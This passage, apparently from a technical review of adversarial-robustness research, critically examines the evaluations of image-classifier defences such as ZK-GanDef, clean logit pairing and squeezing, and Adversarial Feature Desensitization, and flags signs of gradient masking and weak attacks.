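An adaptive attack would not be hard to design. The discriminator receives only the ten logits, and both networks are differentiable, so an attacker could apply the feature-matching approach of Tramèr and colleagues to the logits. A perturbed picture would fool both networks if its logits matched those of an accepted natural picture from another class. It is unknown how often a perturbation within 8/255 can produce such a match. If GanDef-Comb's accuracy under this attack were 60%, the break-even share would rise from 41.8% to 61%. If its accuracy were 48.33% or lower, it would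 never overtake the PGD-only network. If all of the classifier's present errors got past the discriminator, GanDef-Comb would have the same 45.62% accuracy under attack as GanDef without a detector, and its natural accuracy would be 20 points lower.

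## ZK-GanDef, training on random noise instead of attacks

GanDef needs a fresh set of PGD examples for every batch, which take time to compute. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) estimate in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that training against a $k$-step attack takes about $k$ times as long as ordinary training, because each attack step requires a full backward pass. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they used 53 graphics processors for about six days.

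ZK-GanDef, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2019 at DSN, a conference on dependable computing, aims to reduce the computation needed for training. ZK stands for "zero knowledge", which here means that the defender computes no adversarial examples during training. The term is unrelated to zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, and the attacker still has white-box access in the tests. The network trains on natural pictures and on copies with Gaussian noise, where each pixel value shifts by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve. Drawing the noise takes almost no computation. Liu and colleagues also expected the defence to adapt better to new attacks, because its training doesn't depend on any existing one.

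### Clean logit pairing and clean logit squeezing

ZK-GanDef's two baselines, clean logit pairing (CLP) and clean logit squeezing (CLS), both come from Kannan and colleagues. They add noise to a batch of $m$ natural pictures and compute the logits $z_1,\dots,z_m$. With $L_{\text{class}}$ for the ordinary classification loss, the two methods minimise

$$L_{\text{CLP}} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\|z_i - z_{i+m/2}\|_2^2,$$

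$$L_{\text{CLS}} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|z_i\|_2.$$

CLP pairs pictures at random. With ten classes, about nine pairs in ten contain two different classes, yet the penalty still pulls their logits together. Kannan and colleagues meant CLP as a control for adversarial logit pairing, the method that GanDef was compared with, which pairs each picture with its adversarial copy. To their surprise, the control seemed to make networks robust too. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, which stops the network from becoming overconfident, and they tried CLS to test this.

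The algebra supports the connection. For two pictures drawn independently, the expected squared distance between their logits is

$$\mathbb{E}\|z-z'\|^2 = 2\big(\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 - \|\mathbb{E}z\|^2\big),$$

or twice the total variance of the logits. CLP therefore shrinks the logits towards their average, while CLS shrinks them towards zero.

Both penalties conflict with the classification loss. Suppose a network with two equally common classes gives every cat the logits $(4,0)$ and every dog $(0,4)$. Its classification loss is 0.018. Half of all random pairs contain a cat and a dog, and the squared distance between their logits is 32. The other pairs have identical logits, so the average squared distance is 16 and the CLP penalty at $\lambda = 0.5$ is 8. The total loss is lowest when each image's two logits differ by 0.40, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.60.

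It is unclear why this penalty should make the classifier more robust. A network can shrink its logits by dividing the weights and biases of its last layer by a constant greater than 1, which does not change the predicted class of any picture, attacked or not. Training may find a more useful way to lower the penalty, but the loss does not require it.

The reported results were still good. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, CLS had 86.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 93.2% for training on a mixture of natural and PGD examples. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, CLP had 39.1% accuracy at a budget of 12/255, compared with 44.4% for the mixture. Training on noise without either penalty gave about 25% on MNIST.

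### What the discriminator adds, and what noise leaves out

ZK-GanDef uses the same game as GanDef but replaces the PGD examples with noisy images, so the discriminator predicts whether an image was natural or noisy.

ZK-GanDef has a more sensible target than CLP or CLS. CLP's penalty is zero only when every picture has the same logits, and CLS's only when all logits are zero, and either would make classification impossible. ZK-GanDef's discriminator compares natural pictures with noisy ones as groups, so cats and dogs can keep very different logits as long as noise doesn't change the overall distribution.

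GanDef's proof covered the perturbations found by PGD. ZK-GanDef replaces these with random noise, so the ideal classifier in the same proof only has to label natural and noisy images correctly and have the same distribution of logits for both. A network can meet these conditions and still misclassify every adversarial example.

A linear classifier gives some idea of how much less noise affects the score than an attack does. With $n$ pixel values and weights of equal size $w$, an attack with budget $\epsilon$ moves the score by $\epsilon w n$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves it by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma w\sqrt{n}$, because most of the pixel changes cancel out. Typical noise therefore moves the score about as far as an attack with budget $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

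In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained CLP and CLS networks with noise of 0.5 on MNIST and 0.06 on CIFAR-10, presumably on the 0-to-1 scale. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so noise of 0.5 is comparable to an attack with a budget of 0.018, about a seventeenth of the usual 0.3. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.06 is comparable to a budget of 0.0011, or about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, where the usual budget is 8 steps. Training on noise may smooth deep networks in ways that these linear estimates miss, but the estimates agree with the control experiment of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in which training on noise hardly improved accuracy under FGSM.

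### Training time

Liu and colleagues measured seconds per epoch for ZK-GanDef, for PGD training without a discriminator, and for GanDef trained on PGD examples:

| Dataset | ZK-GanDef | PGD training | GanDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.75 | 110.85 | 133 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.20 | 146.91 | 258 |

ZK-GanDef is nearly 13 times as fast as PGD training on MNIST but only about twice as fast on CIFAR-10. The GanDef experiments used 40 attack steps in training on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, which probably explains much of the difference. The rule of Kannan and colleagues would predict a larger speedup on both datasets, but it compares PGD training with ordinary training, whereas ZK-GanDef also processes noisy copies and trains a discriminator.

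The CIFAR-10 figure is the better guide for realistic images. Halving the training time is worthwhile only if the resulting network is robust.

### Accuracy and the DeepFool results

According to the abstract of the ZK-GanDef paper, the method is up to 49.17 points more accurate on adversarial examples than other zero-knowledge methods, and at most 8.46 points less accurate than methods that train on attacks. Its natural accuracy was 79.33% on CIFAR-10 and 81.95% on Fashion-MNIST.

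Training on noise seems to have reduced natural accuracy more than PGD training does. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-only network in the GanDef paper had 82.06% natural accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) later reported 91.64% for an undefended network and 87.14% for a PGD-trained one. The Fashion-MNIST comparison is rough because these figures come from a separate experiment.

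The robustness figures have a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues also tested ZK-GanDef with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and moves the picture towards the nearest decision boundary. Accuracy rose under this attack:

| Dataset | No attack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.95% | 89.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.33% | 86.08% |

This is one of the warning signs described earlier. Without an attack, the classifier misclassified 2,067 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. DeepFool must have corrected at least 675 of these errors, and more if it caused any new ones.

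A possible explanation is that DeepFool starts from the class the network predicts, even if it is wrong, and looks for the smallest change to the picture that leads to a different prediction. If the network has mistaken a cat for a dog, that change may well switch the prediction to "cat" and so correct the error. A sound evaluation would not attack pictures the network already misclassifies, and would count them as errors.

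This does not explain why DeepFool did so little damage to the other pictures. Even if it corrected all 2,067 errors, at least 6,541 of the 7,933 pictures that were initially classified correctly must have stayed correct. DeepFool normally has no fixed budget and continues until the prediction changes, so a working version should fool almost any network. Perhaps the evaluation then cut each perturbation back to the budget, leaving the picture just short of the decision boundary. Whatever the cause, the 86.08% is very weak evidence of robustness.

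A more recent case shows how misleading such a result can be. Sabre, a defence accepted at IEEE S&P 2024, was claimed to cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at a budget of 8/255. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists higher accuracy under attack than without one among the flaws in Sabre's evaluation. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, traced the failure to a bug in the evaluation code. Changing one line reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. ZK-GanDef's results also include higher accuracy under attack than without one, though it may not have a bug of this kind.

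### BIM, PGD and the borrowed rows

BIM reduced one ZK-GanDef network to 46.27% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to only 54.85%. The two attacks differ only in PGD's random start, so with enough steps and restarts PGD should lower accuracy at least as much. The 8.6-point gap suggests that PGD stopped early or got stuck at a poor local maximum.

Some gap between BIM and PGD is normal in this group's work. In the GanDef paper, BIM lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.7 points more than the shorter version of PGD on every defended network. In the 2020 tests by Liu and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by 5.1 points more than 40-step PGD on a PGD-trained Fashion-MNIST network. A gap of 8.6 points is therefore larger than usual but doesn't prove gradient masking. Still, 54.85% is the wrong figure to quote, because BIM, a simpler attack, had already reduced the network's accuracy to 46.27%.

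The ZK-GanDef paper reprints the GanDef paper's CIFAR-10 results for PGD training and GanDef, both of which train on attacks (51.51% and 49.21%), but labels these 7-step results as 20-step ones. It is therefore unclear how many steps the attack on ZK-GanDef itself had.

If Liu and colleagues also tested ZK-GanDef with 7 steps, the comparison is fair but the attack was weaker than they say. If they tested it with 20 steps, the borrowed rows make the other two methods look more than three points better than they should, so ZK-GanDef came closer to them than the table shows. In either case, we can't be sure that the attack found most of ZK-GanDef's adversarial examples.

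### What happened to CLP and CLS under stronger attacks

Mosbach and colleagues retested CLP and CLS six months before the ZK-GanDef paper appeared. They trained their own networks because Kannan and colleagues had not released theirs. They attacked these networks first with the usual PGD settings, then with many combinations of step size and number of steps. Finally, they restarted the attack many times and kept the worst result for each image.

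On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, the usual attack takes 40 steps of 0.01, and the stronger attack takes 200 steps of about 0.2, with up to 10,000 starts. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, the usual attack takes 10 steps of 2/255, and the stronger attack takes 400 steps of 4/255, with up to 100 starts. Adversarial training here means training only on PGD examples.

| Dataset | Training | Natural | Usual PGD | Stronger PGD, one start | Stronger PGD, many starts |
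|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CLP | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | CLS | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLP | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLS | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Almost all the apparent robustness of CLP and CLS disappeared, while adversarial training on MNIST lost only 7 points. On CIFAR-10, the usual attack made CLS look 11 points more robust than adversarial training, but under the strongest attack CLS was 5 points less robust. All the CIFAR-10 figures are low because the attack budget is twice the usual one.

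Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual pictures. For CLP and CLS, the loss surface could have so many local maxima that an attack taking small steps from a single starting point got stuck. For some pictures, the attack worked only from a good starting point. This differs from the masking described earlier, where very large logits make the gradient vanish. Here the logits are small and the gradient exists, but following it leads to a local maximum where the attack fails.

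SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone, reduced accuracy on MNIST to 44.8% for CLP and 54.1% for CLS. It did more damage than PGD at the usual settings despite using less information about the network, which is also a standard warning sign.

These results weaken the case for ZK-GanDef in two ways. First, its reported advantage of up to 49 points is over methods that have almost no robustness. Second, those methods may have performed better with different settings. Neither CLP nor CLS trained successfully on CIFAR-10 in the ZK-GanDef experiments, but Mosbach and colleagues trained both on that dataset with weaker noise, so the settings probably caused the failure.

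Second, the MNIST test of ZK-GanDef used PGD with a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, the same settings that overstated the accuracy of CLP by 58 points and of CLS by 66. Like those two defences, ZK-GanDef trains on noise and constrains the logits without training on attacks. It might still be more robust than they are, because its discriminator constrains the logits differently. But accuracy under this attack cannot establish that, and the DeepFool results make it less plausible. Nobody appears to have published an independent retest of ZK-GanDef, although AutoAttack would run directly on a trained copy.

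### The return to adversarial examples

Two months after ZK-GanDef, the same researchers tried another way to reduce the computation needed for training. *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) returns to training on adversarial examples and spreads the steps of an iterative attack over many epochs.

In the first epoch, the training procedure perturbs each picture with one gradient step, using a tenth of the budget. It stores the perturbed picture and adds another step in the next epoch, using the gradient from the network's new weights. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, a pixel can change by 0.03 per epoch and reach the limit after ten epochs. After 20 epochs, the procedure starts again from the natural picture. Each epoch therefore needs only one attack step, as in FGSM training, but in most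 epochs the network trains on stronger examples built over several steps.

| Training on MNIST | FGSM | BIM, 10 steps | BIM, 30 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM examples | 98.65% | 2.16% | 2.13% | 17.12 |
| Steps spread over epochs | 96.71% | 94.21% | 94.04% | 18.68 |
| 10-step BIM examples | 96.74% | 93.29% | 93.24% | 56.47 |
| 30-step BIM examples | 95.71% | 93.39% | 93.51% | 142.37 |

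ZK-GanDef matched networks trained on full BIM examples, and each epoch took about a second and a half longer than with FGSM training. On Fashion-MNIST, at a perturbation budget of 0.2, its accuracy under the 10-step attack was within half a point of that of the network trained on 30-step BIM, but under the 30-step attack it was almost five points lower.

The 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues extends the method to CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, the network had 77.21% natural accuracy and 43.78% under 20-step PGD, compared with 80.83% and 46.80% for a network trained on BIM examples. Total training time was 76% shorter, at 26,692 seconds instead of 111,373. The network's accuracy was almost the same under BIM (43.69%) and PGD (43.78%), without the gap seen with ZK-GanDef. The tests still used ordinary gradient attacks, without AutoAttack or a search over step sizes.

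In the 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues also added a loss term from another defence, ATDA, to training on BIM examples. The term pulls the overall statistics of the predictions on natural and adversarial examples together without a discriminator. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it left accuracy under BIM unchanged or slightly lower, and it reduced accuracy under PGD, especially when the term was given a larger weight. Liu and colleagues suspected that PGD's random starting points violate the statistical assumptions behind the term. Matching the two groups, which is GanDef's central idea, therefore did not improve on adversarial training in this test. The result doesn't carry over directly to GanDef, because a discriminator doesn't rely on those assumptions.

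The paper cites ZK-GanDef only as a source for the claim that adversarial training takes a lot of computation. It compares the new method with two other defences that need little computation, but not with ZK-GanDef.

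## Adversarial Feature Desensitization, a discriminator for each class

A3T and GanDef guard against swaps between classes, such as that of cats and dogs, by training the classifier on the correct labels of adversarial examples. Adversarial Feature Desensitization (AFD), which Bashivan and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, uses only natural examples in its classification loss and gives the correct class to the discriminator instead. It is a close relative of A2T, the version of A3T that ignores the labels of adversarial examples, but has a stronger training attack, a deeper network and tests on four datasets. (A different method, from *AFD* (2024), has the same abbreviation but works by disentangling features.)

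### A bound on the adversarial error

AFD applies the domain-adaptation theory of Ben-David and colleagues, with natural examples as the source domain and adversarial examples as the target. Let $h$ be the classifier's last layer, which turns features into a predicted class. Let $e_{\text{nat}}(h)$ be its error on natural examples and $e_{\text{adv}}(h)$ its error on the examples that a particular attack produces. The bound is

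$$e_{\text{adv}}(h) \;\le\; e_{\text{nat}}(h) + \tfrac12 d + c.$$

To derive it, let $h^*$ be the last layer with the lowest combined error on the two domains, and let $c$ be that combined error, $e_{\text{nat}}(h^*) + e_{\text{adv}}(h^*)$. Write $\delta_{\text{nat}}$ and $\delta_{\text{adv}}$ for the share of natural and adversarial examples on which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. If $h$ misclassifies an adversarial example, then either $h^*$ misclassifies it too or the two disagree, so

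$$e_{\text{adv}}(h) \le e_{\text{adv}}(h^*) + \delta_{\text{adv}}.$$

The distance $d$ is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of last layers, between a pair's disagreement rates on natural and adversarial features. Hence $\delta_{\text{adv}} \le \delta_{\text{nat}} + \tfrac12 d$. When $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on a natural example, at least one of them is wrong, so $\delta_{\text{nat}} \le e_{\text{nat}}(h) + e_{\text{nat}}(h^*)$. Substituting these two inequalities into the first one gives the bound.

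Nobody can check every pair of last layers, but a discriminator can estimate the distance. Suppose it recognises a share $a$ of the natural features and a share $b$ of the adversarial ones. The region it labels natural then contains a share $a$ of the natural features and $1-b$ of the adversarial ones, a difference of $a+b-1$. Two last layers also disagree on some region of the feature space, so if the discriminator is flexible enough to mark any such region, the best one satisfies

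$$\tfrac12 d \le a+b-1.$$

A discriminator that is right 80% of the time on each domain gives a half-distance of at most $0.8+0.8-1 = 0.6$. With a natural error of 14% and $c=0$, this bounds the adversarial error at 74%, so the bound is informative only when the discriminator is close to chance. A badly trained discriminator underestimates the distance, so the true error may exceed the calculated bound.

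### The constant, and what the class label adds

Bashivan and colleagues correctly describe $c$ as constant with respect to $h$, but $c$ depends on the layers that produce the features, which AFD also trains.

The one-dimensional problem from *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* shows why this matters. The source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and the target inputs between 1 and 2. Class 1 contains the source inputs above −0.5 and the target inputs below 1.5. The rule "class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is always right on both domains, so $c=0$. If the feature extractor moves the source inputs up by one and the target inputs down by one, both sets of features fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and the distance between them is zero. But the upper half is now class 1 in the source and class 0 in the target, and the lower half is the reverse. Any rule is therefore wrong about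 each point in exactly one of the domains, so $c$ has risen to 1.

The same paper proves that matching the features must cause errors if the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains. In its experiments with three sets of digit images, accuracy on the target domain peaked within ten iterations and then declined. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) addresses this problem by matching the features within each class. AFD doesn't have unequal proportions, because every adversarial example has the label of its natural original. Swapped classes are still a problem for AFD, and the class label helps with them.

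Knowing the class in fact removes $c$ from the bound. Consider a very simple discriminator that labels features natural if the last layer predicts the correct class from them, and adversarial if it predicts any other class. It recognises a share $a = 1-e_{\text{nat}}$ of natural examples and a share $b = e_{\text{adv}}$ of adversarial ones, so

$$a+b-1 = e_{\text{adv}} - e_{\text{nat}}.$$

The best discriminator that knows the class does at least as well as this one. If it does no better than chance, the classifier makes no more errors under attack than on natural examples. The cited theorem doesn't include this argument, because its discriminators don't know the class, but the argument justifies AFD better than the theorem does.

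### An upper bound for one attack

Both versions of the bound concern the examples that one attack produces, but Bashivan and colleagues expect AFD to generalise to other attacks better than adversarial training does. They reason that PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the true adversarial error. AFD minimises an upper bound, which they think is more likely to cover stronger and unseen attacks.

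The mistake in this argument is to conflate the error under the attack used in training with the error under the best possible attack. AFD's upper bound applies to the first, which is only a lower bound on the second. On CIFAR-10, AFD's error is roughly 41% under PGD and 63% under AutoAttack. An upper bound of 45% on the PGD error could be valid and still be about 18 points below the AutoAttack error.

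Bashivan and colleagues also argue that AFD may protect against any perturbation the discriminator could detect, because it updates the features to fool the discriminator rather than to lower the loss on particular adversarial examples. But the discriminator learns what perturbed features look like from the same PGD examples, and nothing ensures that it can detect the effects of a different attack. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee robustness to untested attacks, and that domain adaptation has the same problem.

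Three of the AFD researchers later worked on *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022), which treats every attack as a separate domain. In that study, an image network trained to identify which attack had perturbed a CIFAR-10 picture was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. It could to some extent distinguish attacks with the same type of limit and the same budget. The network worked from pixels, so this does not prove that different attacks leave different traces in AFD's features, but it suggests that "the adversarial domain" is a collection of domains and that AFD trains on only one of them.

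Their own method penalises differences in loss between several training attacks. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy against all the attacks in the study was 23.5%, compared with 16.9% for ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack alone fell slightly, from 44.8% to 43.1%.

### Three updates for each batch

For each batch of natural pictures $x$ with classes $y$, AFD first runs a version of PGD with an automatic step size against the current network to get adversarial examples $x'$. Let $F$ be the feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, and let $D(z,y)$ be the discriminator's raw score for features $z$ and class $y$, with high scores meaning "natural". Training then makes three updates:

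| Update | Loss for one picture | Weights changed | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | $-\log P(y\mid x)$ | extractor and last layer | 0.1 |
| Discrimination | $S(-D(F(x),y)) + S(D(F(x'),y))$ | discriminator | 0.1 |
| Desensitisation | $S(-D(F(x'),y))$ | extractor | 0.5 |

Here $S(t) = \log(1+e^t)$, so $S(-D)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator gives to "natural". Apart from the class label, the last two losses are the same as in A3T. A3T adds its encoder loss to the classification loss with a weight $\beta$. AFD takes a separate step for each loss, so the ratio of the learning rates acts roughly like $\beta = 5$, compared with 1 in A3T. Bashivan and colleagues chose the rates by testing combinations on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures they had set aside.

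AFD does not really have ten discriminators for ten classes. It uses a projection discriminator, a design from image-generating GANs, in which all classes share most of the network. Three fully connected layers turn the features into a vector $\varphi(z)$, and in its simplest form the score is

$$D(z,y) = (w + v_y)\cdot\varphi(z),$$

where $w$ is a vector common to all classes and $v_y$ is a learned vector for class $y$.

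To see how this detects a swap, suppose natural cats have features $\varphi = (4,0)$ and natural dogs have $(0,4)$. Let $w = 0$, $v_{\text{cat}} = (0.5,-0.5)$ and $v_{\text{dog}} = (-0.5,0.5)$. A natural cat then scores 2, and the discriminator gives it an 88% chance of being natural. If an attack gives the cat a dog's features, the score falls to −2 and the chance to 12%. The desensitisation loss on that cat rises from 0.13 to 2.13.

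The discriminator also uses spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1 would then stretch them by 1 and 1/3. Leaky ReLU, the activation function between the layers, never increases distances either, so $\varphi$ changes by at most as much as the features do. Without this limit, tiny differences in the features could change the discriminator's output sharply and give the extractor erratic gradients.

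Bashivan and colleagues tested three discriminators on MNIST under PGD with a budget of 0.3:

| Discriminator | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One layer, with the class | 85.96% |
| Three layers, without the class | 90.73% |
| Three layers, with the class | 97.03% |

Giving the three-layer discriminator the class removes about two thirds of the errors under attack. Without the class, no loss uses the labels of adversarial examples, yet robust accuracy is still above 90%. Training therefore seldom produced swaps on MNIST, which agrees with the results for A2T. The additional depth mattered more than the class, so a discriminator as small as A3T's may have been too weak to show what the method can do.

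### The ordinary and the Wasserstein loss

The version with the losses given above is called AFD-DCGAN, after a well-known GAN for images. A second version, AFD-WGAN, uses the losses of the Wasserstein GAN. Its discriminator minimises $-D(F(x),y) + D(F(x'),y)$, the difference between the average scores of the two domains, and its extractor minimises $-D(F(x'),y)$. (The paper prints the extractor's loss with the natural example $x$. This is presumably a slip, since raising the scores of natural features would push the two domains further apart.)

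If the discriminator's score cannot change faster than its input, the largest possible difference between its average scores for natural and adversarial features is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one set of features would have to move to coincide with the other. Suppose all the natural features of a class lie at 0 and all the adversarial ones at 2. The Wasserstein distance is 2, and it falls to 0.1 if the adversarial features move to 0.1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the ordinary GAN loss measures, stays at its maximum of $\log 2$ throughout, because a discriminator can still separate the two points perfectly. The extractor's Wasserstein loss therefore falls as the adversarial features approach the natural ones, even before they coincide.

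Bashivan and colleagues suggest this as one reason AFD-WGAN did better in most of their tests. The other reason they give is that Wasserstein GANs are less prone to mode collapse, where a generator produces only a few kinds of output. In AFD, mode collapse would mean that the extractor maps perturbed pictures to a limited range of features.

The Wasserstein version follows the theory less closely, though. In the example, the half-distance in the bound is 1 whether the adversarial features lie at 2 or at 0.1, so the loss can fall a lot without improving the guarantee. Lowering the loss may still help in practice, since a shift of 0.1 in the features hardly changes the scores of a linear last layer. *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2020) starts from the same theory and also trains a discriminator on features, but replaces the ordinary GAN loss with a squared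 error.

### Results on four datasets

Bashivan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with AFD and two baselines, adversarial training and TRADES. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced collection of photographs that they shrank further to 32 by 32 pixels. The test budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.031 for both CIFAR datasets and 0.015 for Tiny ImageNet, presumably on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. PGD took 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on the others.

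| Dataset | Training | Natural | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 99.35% | 95.66% | 89.99% |
| | TRADES | 99.14% | 94.81% | 88.66% |
| | AFD-DCGAN | 99.24% | 95.72% | 88.79% |
| | AFD-WGAN | 99.14% | 97.68% | 90.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.92% | 40.07% | 36.14% |
| | TRADES | 81.94% | 53.30% | 43.48% |
| | AFD-DCGAN | 86.82% | 44.35% | 34.46% |
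| | AFD-WGAN | 85.95% | 59.38% | 37.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 56.49% | 18.54% | 18.30% |
| | TRADES | 60.32% | 25.11% | 21.10% |
| | AFD-DCGAN | 60.95% | 18.06% | 16.31% |
| | AFD-WGAN | 58.87% | 22.35% | 18.00% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training | 43.80% | 12.62% | 9.48% |
| | TRADES | 37.70% | 13.26% | 12.57% |
| | AFD-WGAN | 47.70% | 11.49% | 9.45% |

According to the paper, AFD-WGAN was consistently at the top on MNIST and CIFAR-10. That is true under PGD, but under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 it is six points below TRADES. AFD-WGAN's accuracy under AutoAttack differs from adversarial training's by 0.13, 1.19, −0.30 and −0.03 points on the four datasets. These differences are too small to interpret, particularly because the experiments were not repeated, according to the paper's checklist.

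On the most favourable reading, AFD-WGAN matches adversarial training under AutoAttack without using adversarial examples in its classification loss. It also has higher natural accuracy on the two harder datasets, by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.9 on Tiny ImageNet. Compared with TRADES on Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy is about three points lower under AutoAttack, but its natural accuracy is ten points higher. On CIFAR-100, TRADES is better on both measures.

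The CIFAR-10 baseline was also weak. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on PGD examples at 8/255, with five times the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a carefully chosen learning-rate schedule. The network had 44.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 80.8% natural accuracy. Tuning seems to improve robustness much more than AFD's discriminator does, although natural accuracy fell, and AFD might benefit from the same tuning.

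### The 22-point gap on CIFAR-10

AFD-WGAN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 22 points, from 59.38% to 37.33%, when AutoAttack replaces PGD. The drop is four points for adversarial training and about ten for both TRADES and AFD-DCGAN. Croce and Hein found a gap of only about three points between the published PGD result and AutoAttack for the original TRADES network, so the PGD test here may have been rather weak for every network. That would explain only part of AFD-WGAN's drop.

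*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports a gap of 18 points for feature scattering, which also did badly under AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests. Several adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks in the same comparison lose only one or two points.

One explanation is gradient masking, and another is that AFD adapted to its training attack. Both the training attack and the PGD test follow the gradient of the classification loss, while AutoAttack includes attacks that optimise other objectives and may change the features in ways the discriminator never learned to detect. In that case the gradients would not be masked, and PGD would reliably find adversarial examples if it maximised a different loss.

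The results at larger budgets favour gradient masking. Bashivan and colleagues report the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, scaled so that perfect accuracy at every budget gives 1. On CIFAR-10 the budgets go up to 32/255:

| Training | Area under PGD | Area under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| TRADES | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| AFD-WGAN | 0.56 | 0.24 |

An area of 0.56 means that AFD-WGAN's accuracy under PGD averages 56% over the whole range. Budgets up to 8/255 make up a quarter of the range and, given the accuracies already reported, contribute at most 0.20. Accuracy must therefore average about 48% between 8/255 and 32/255. If accuracy never rises with the budget and straight lines connect the tested points, it must be at least 45% under PGD at 16/255, twice the training budget. The same calculation for AutoAttack gives at most 12%. A curve this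 flat under PGD is a warning sign of gradient masking. Adaptation to the training attack would not easily explain it, since a working PGD attack should succeed far more often when its budget doubles or quadruples.

The MNIST results are similar. The reported area of 0.92 implies that AFD-WGAN has at least 70% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.4. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a strong PGD attack at that budget on ten MNIST networks, and none kept more than 5.1% accuracy. Their networks were smaller and not convolutional, so the comparison is only suggestive.

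These areas are also the main evidence for the claim that AFD generalises more widely. AFD-WGAN has the largest area under most of the nine attacks on MNIST and both CIFAR datasets, often by a wide margin. But if its gradients mislead PGD, they may also mislead the other gradient attacks. Under AutoAttack, AFD-WGAN's area is never more than 0.02 above that of adversarial training, and is below that of TRADES on every dataset except MNIST.

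Bashivan and colleagues report only the combined AutoAttack result. Separate results for its four attacks would help to settle whether AFD masks gradients, because a large drop in accuracy under Square, which uses no gradients, would point to masking. The code and trained networks are public, so anyone could run this test, but nobody appears to have published an independent retest of AFD.

### Does the estimated distance predict the error?

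Bashivan and colleagues also tested the theory. They used the discriminator trained on PGD examples with a budget of 0.031 to estimate the distance between natural and adversarial features for several attacks and budgets, then compared this distance with the gap between adversarial and natural error. The two were closely related, even for attacks that AFD had not trained on.

This is weaker support than it seems, because a discriminator that is given the correct class can succeed simply by detecting misclassification. As shown above, the simplest such discriminator gives an estimate exactly equal to the gap in error. The close relation may therefore mean only that the trained discriminator learned to check whether the features match the class.

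The same reasoning shows how far AFD-WGAN's features are from being invariant. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the simple discriminator would recognise 85.95% of natural examples and 62.67% of adversarial ones, an average of 74%. If the features were fully invariant, the average would be 50%.

### Low-dimensional features

If a network discards everything that an attacker can manipulate, its features may vary in fewer directions. Bashivan and colleagues counted how many principal components (independent directions of variation) account for 99% of the variance in the features of the test pictures:

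| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural examples only | 9 | 70 | 376 |
| Adversarial training | 9 | 75 | 440 |
| TRADES | 14 | 70 | 339 |
| AFD | 9 | 12 | 304 |

The paper's text gives AFD's dimensions as 6, 9 and 76, and does not explain the difference. The reduction on CIFAR-10 is large by either count. Either 9 or 12 dimensions would fit features that gather tightly around one centre per class, since ten points span at most nine dimensions.

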